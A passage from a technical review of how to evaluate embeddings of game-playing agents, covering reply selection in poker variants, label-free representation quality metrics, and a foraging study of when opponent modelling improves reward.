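
ŷ = u·z₁ + v·z₂ + b,

which gives each player a separate strength score and adds the two. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three pure strategies beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all have the same average payoff. The best prediction of this form is zero for every pairing, and it misses everything that matters in the game. The action table's 78.0 per cent in Kuhn poker therefore suggests that, among random agents, payoffs depend mostly on how well each player plays in general.

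Another experiment in the same paper does test interaction, by using embeddings to choose a reply to a new opponent. Wang and colleagues held out 50 agents as opponents and kept the other 450 as a library of possible replies, whose payoffs against each other were known. To estimate how well a library agent would do against a new opponent, they averaged its known payoffs, giving more weight to games against agents whose embeddings resembled the opponent's. They then chose the agent with the highest estimate.

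The obvious baseline is to always play the agent with the best average payoff across all opponents, and the upper limit is to play the best library agent for each opponent.

| Method | Liar's Dice | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| Random library agent | −0.006 | −0.221 |
| Best agent on average | 0.343 | 0.923 |
| Choice using trajectory embeddings | 0.351 | 0.935 |
| Best agent for each opponent | 0.538 | 1.899 |

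The embeddings closed about 4 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the limit in Liar's Dice, with a gain on nine of ten seeds. In Leduc they closed about 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The encoder identified nine out of ten Liar's Dice agents, but its embeddings were almost no help in choosing how to play against them.

The Grover embeddings did not improve on the baseline. Their cosine similarities in Liar's Dice averaged 0.90 and varied little, so every known agent received nearly the same weight. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the similarities might have spread them out.

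Wang and colleagues also trained a linear map to make the trajectory embeddings of two agents similar when their payoffs were correlated. The resulting similarities had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ones during training, but the map did not improve the choice of replies. They conclude that the embeddings lack the necessary information, but the experiment supports only the conclusion that a linear map trained on 450 agents could not extract it. A nonlinear map or a larger library might do better.

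They suggest training on payoffs as one possible remedy. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues already do something similar in their system, MIX, whose reward encoder is trained contrastively to match the learning agent's observations with its future rewards. They prove that as the embedding contains more information about these rewards, an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty about the total return falls, though the uncertainty itself need not.

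These comparisons also give a reason not to decide in advance what an embedding should hold. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next move matters, while in chess a player also has to anticipate positions many moves ahead. MIX adapts the representation to the task by learning weights for its encoders.

### Whether scores of the embedding predict usefulness

The evidence from agent modelling is thin. In Grover and colleagues' experiments, the lowest cluster ratio did not always coincide with the highest reward. *TransAM* (2025) reports that a transformer encoder modelled other agents better and earned higher returns in cooperative, competitive and mixed environments. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that better modelling caused the higher returns, because both improvements appeared together in one new system.

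*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) is a much larger study, comparing 260 computer vision models on six datasets. It tests whether measures computed from a model's embeddings alone, without labels, predict how accurately a simple classifier will work on those embeddings.

One such measure, RankMe, measures how many directions the embedding uses. It divides the singular values of the embedding matrix by their sum and takes the exponential of their entropy. In the four-agent example, modellers A and B score 2, and C, which stores the cost on a tenth of the scale, scores 1.36. But two random numbers unrelated to the agents would also score 2. Arputharaj and colleagues expected this weakness, and suggested that RankMe would detect an embedding that has collapsed into a few directions but be less informative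 about its quality.

The most reliable predictor was *intrinsic dimension*. It estimates how many directions the embeddings vary in locally by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Even its reliability depended on the architecture and the training objective, so a measure that ranks LSTM modellers well might fail on transformers or on a mix of the two.

A measure can predict how well one type of classifier performs on a representation without predicting how useful the representation is more generally. The *condition number* is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Arputharaj and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy when they fitted the classifier by least squares, which is sensitive to this ratio. The correlation disappeared when they classified each image by its nearest neighbours instead.

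Measures that use known factors, such as probes and disentanglement scores, might predict usefulness better because they have more information, but Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled image models did not reliably need fewer labels to learn. A proper test for agent modellers would need many more of them than the poker comparison had. If an experimenter found a correlation of 0.5 between a measure and the reward, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8 with 12 modellers, and from about 0.4 to 0.6 with 260.

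### When a model of the opponent helps

Reward is also an imperfect standard, because it depends on more than the model of the opponent. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied this in a game where two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each agent sees only the squares within two or five steps, and walls block its view. One map has five pieces of food close together in the middle, and the other has seven spread out behind walls.

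The modeller is a transformer that receives the learning agent's recent observations and outputs a heatmap of the probability that the opponent is heading for each square. After each episode, the squares where the opponent found food serve as the correct answers. The learning agent's network receives the heatmap as an extra layer added to its view of the grid. The baseline is the same network without the heatmap.

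Petran and Edelkamp trained both versions with three seeds against a greedy opponent that goes for the nearest food. They tested both against this opponent, against a simpler forager that the learner had not faced in training, and against a tracker that sees the whole map and tries to take the food nearest the learner. To find out whether the learner used the heatmap, they also replaced it with zeros during testing.

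The next table gives the results on the map with scattered food, where an equal split is 3.5 pieces each. The advantage is how much more food the learner with the heatmap collected than the baseline, shown with the standard deviation across seeds. In these runs, the learner updated its estimates from the rewards of three steps at a time.

| Opponent | Range of sight | Advantage | Advantage with the heatmap set to zero |
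|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | 2 | +0.64 ± 0.20 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | 5 | +0.41 ± 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Simple forager | 2 | +0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple forager | 5 | +0.52 ± 0.10 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 ± 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 ± 0.09 | −0.10 |

With only three seeds, the 95 per cent intervals on the advantage exclude zero for the greedy forager at both ranges and for the simple forager at the longer range. The advantage against the tracker was close to zero. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's movements give the learner new information about where on the map the forager's goal is, whereas a tracker's goal depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already has.

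On the map with crowded food, the heatmap helped little because both versions did about as well as possible once training succeeded. A learner that loses one piece of food there can quickly find another. The same kind of opponent model was useful on the other map.

When the learner updated from one step at a time, much of the heatmap's benefit evidently came from helping the learner during training. Updating this way makes training harder, and the baseline often learned badly or failed altogether. With the short range of sight on the crowded map, the heatmap gave an advantage of 0.57 against the greedy forager. Setting the heatmap to zero during testing reduced this only to 0.53, so the finished learner hardly needed it. Someone who looked only at the reward would have thought the model was informing the learner's decisions during play.

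The baseline was also at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to modelling opponents. The heatmap summarises a history of observations that the baseline never received, and the modeller had trained beforehand on games between scripted agents, including the simple forager. When both versions received a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.96 to 0.04 with the longer range of sight and from 0.90 to 0.60 with the shorter range. An experimenter could control for the history by giving the baseline a memory of the same size.

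Setting the heatmap to zero is a rough test because the training data had no empty heatmaps, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Heatmaps from other episodes would look normal but contain the wrong information, like the swapped embeddings that Grover and colleagues gave their wrestlers.

### Whether tasks should decide

The argument for judging modellers by task performance is that people build them to use them. A team that wants an agent to play well against new opponents can measure how well it plays. A disentanglement or clustering score is at best a substitute for that measurement, and the vision study suggests that such substitutes can be unreliable. The poker results also support this argument, because the trajectory encoder did better than the Grover encoder at recognition but worse at predicting payoffs, and no single general score of an embedding could have produced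 both rankings.

The opposing argument is that each task tests too little. The foraging results depend not only on the modeller but also on the map, the range of sight, the opponent and the training method, so a good result may not carry over to even a slightly different game. Tasks can also fail to reveal differences between embeddings when nearly all agents perform perfectly. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, 99.2 per cent of agents with more than 16 embedding dimensions sorted sequences of six items perfectly.

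Image and speech encoders that do equally well on ordinary tasks can also respond very differently when one property of the input changes. One test is to train a probe for a property such as brightness, then alter the pictures' saturation and measure how much the probe's error grows. With SimCLR, an encoder trained to give similar embeddings to differently coloured versions of a picture, the brightness probe holds up fairly well, but a saturation probe becomes less accurate when brightness changes. Testing the probes only on unaltered pictures would not reveal this asymmetry.

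The same test is easy to run on generated agents. The experimenter trains a probe to predict the preferred object, regenerates the test agents with a larger penalty for moving and everything else unchanged, and checks whether the probe still predicts it accurately. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a large penalty can hide an agent's preference.

Someone who favors evaluating on tasks can reply that this is another task, and so is every probe. If so, the remedy for a narrow test is a wider set of tests, as it was for prediction accuracy. This reply is largely right, and it reduces the disagreement to the practical question of whether the experimenter knows how people will use the embedding.

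If the use is known and fixed, results on that use should outweigh any score of the embedding. Such scores can still help explain a failure. In the experiment on choosing replies, the Grover embeddings gave the same result as the baseline because their similarities were nearly uniform, which gives the experimenter something to try next. If the uses haven't been specified yet, the experimenter can't test them and has to rely on more general properties of the embedding, such as whether a probe for one factor still works when another changes.

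Interpretability seems the hardest purpose to turn into a task, but an experimenter could do it by showing people the embeddings of several agents, with examples of how some of them behave, and asking them to predict what the others will do. If people predict no better with a disentangled embedding than with a rotated copy of it, the separate axes are not helping them understand the agents.
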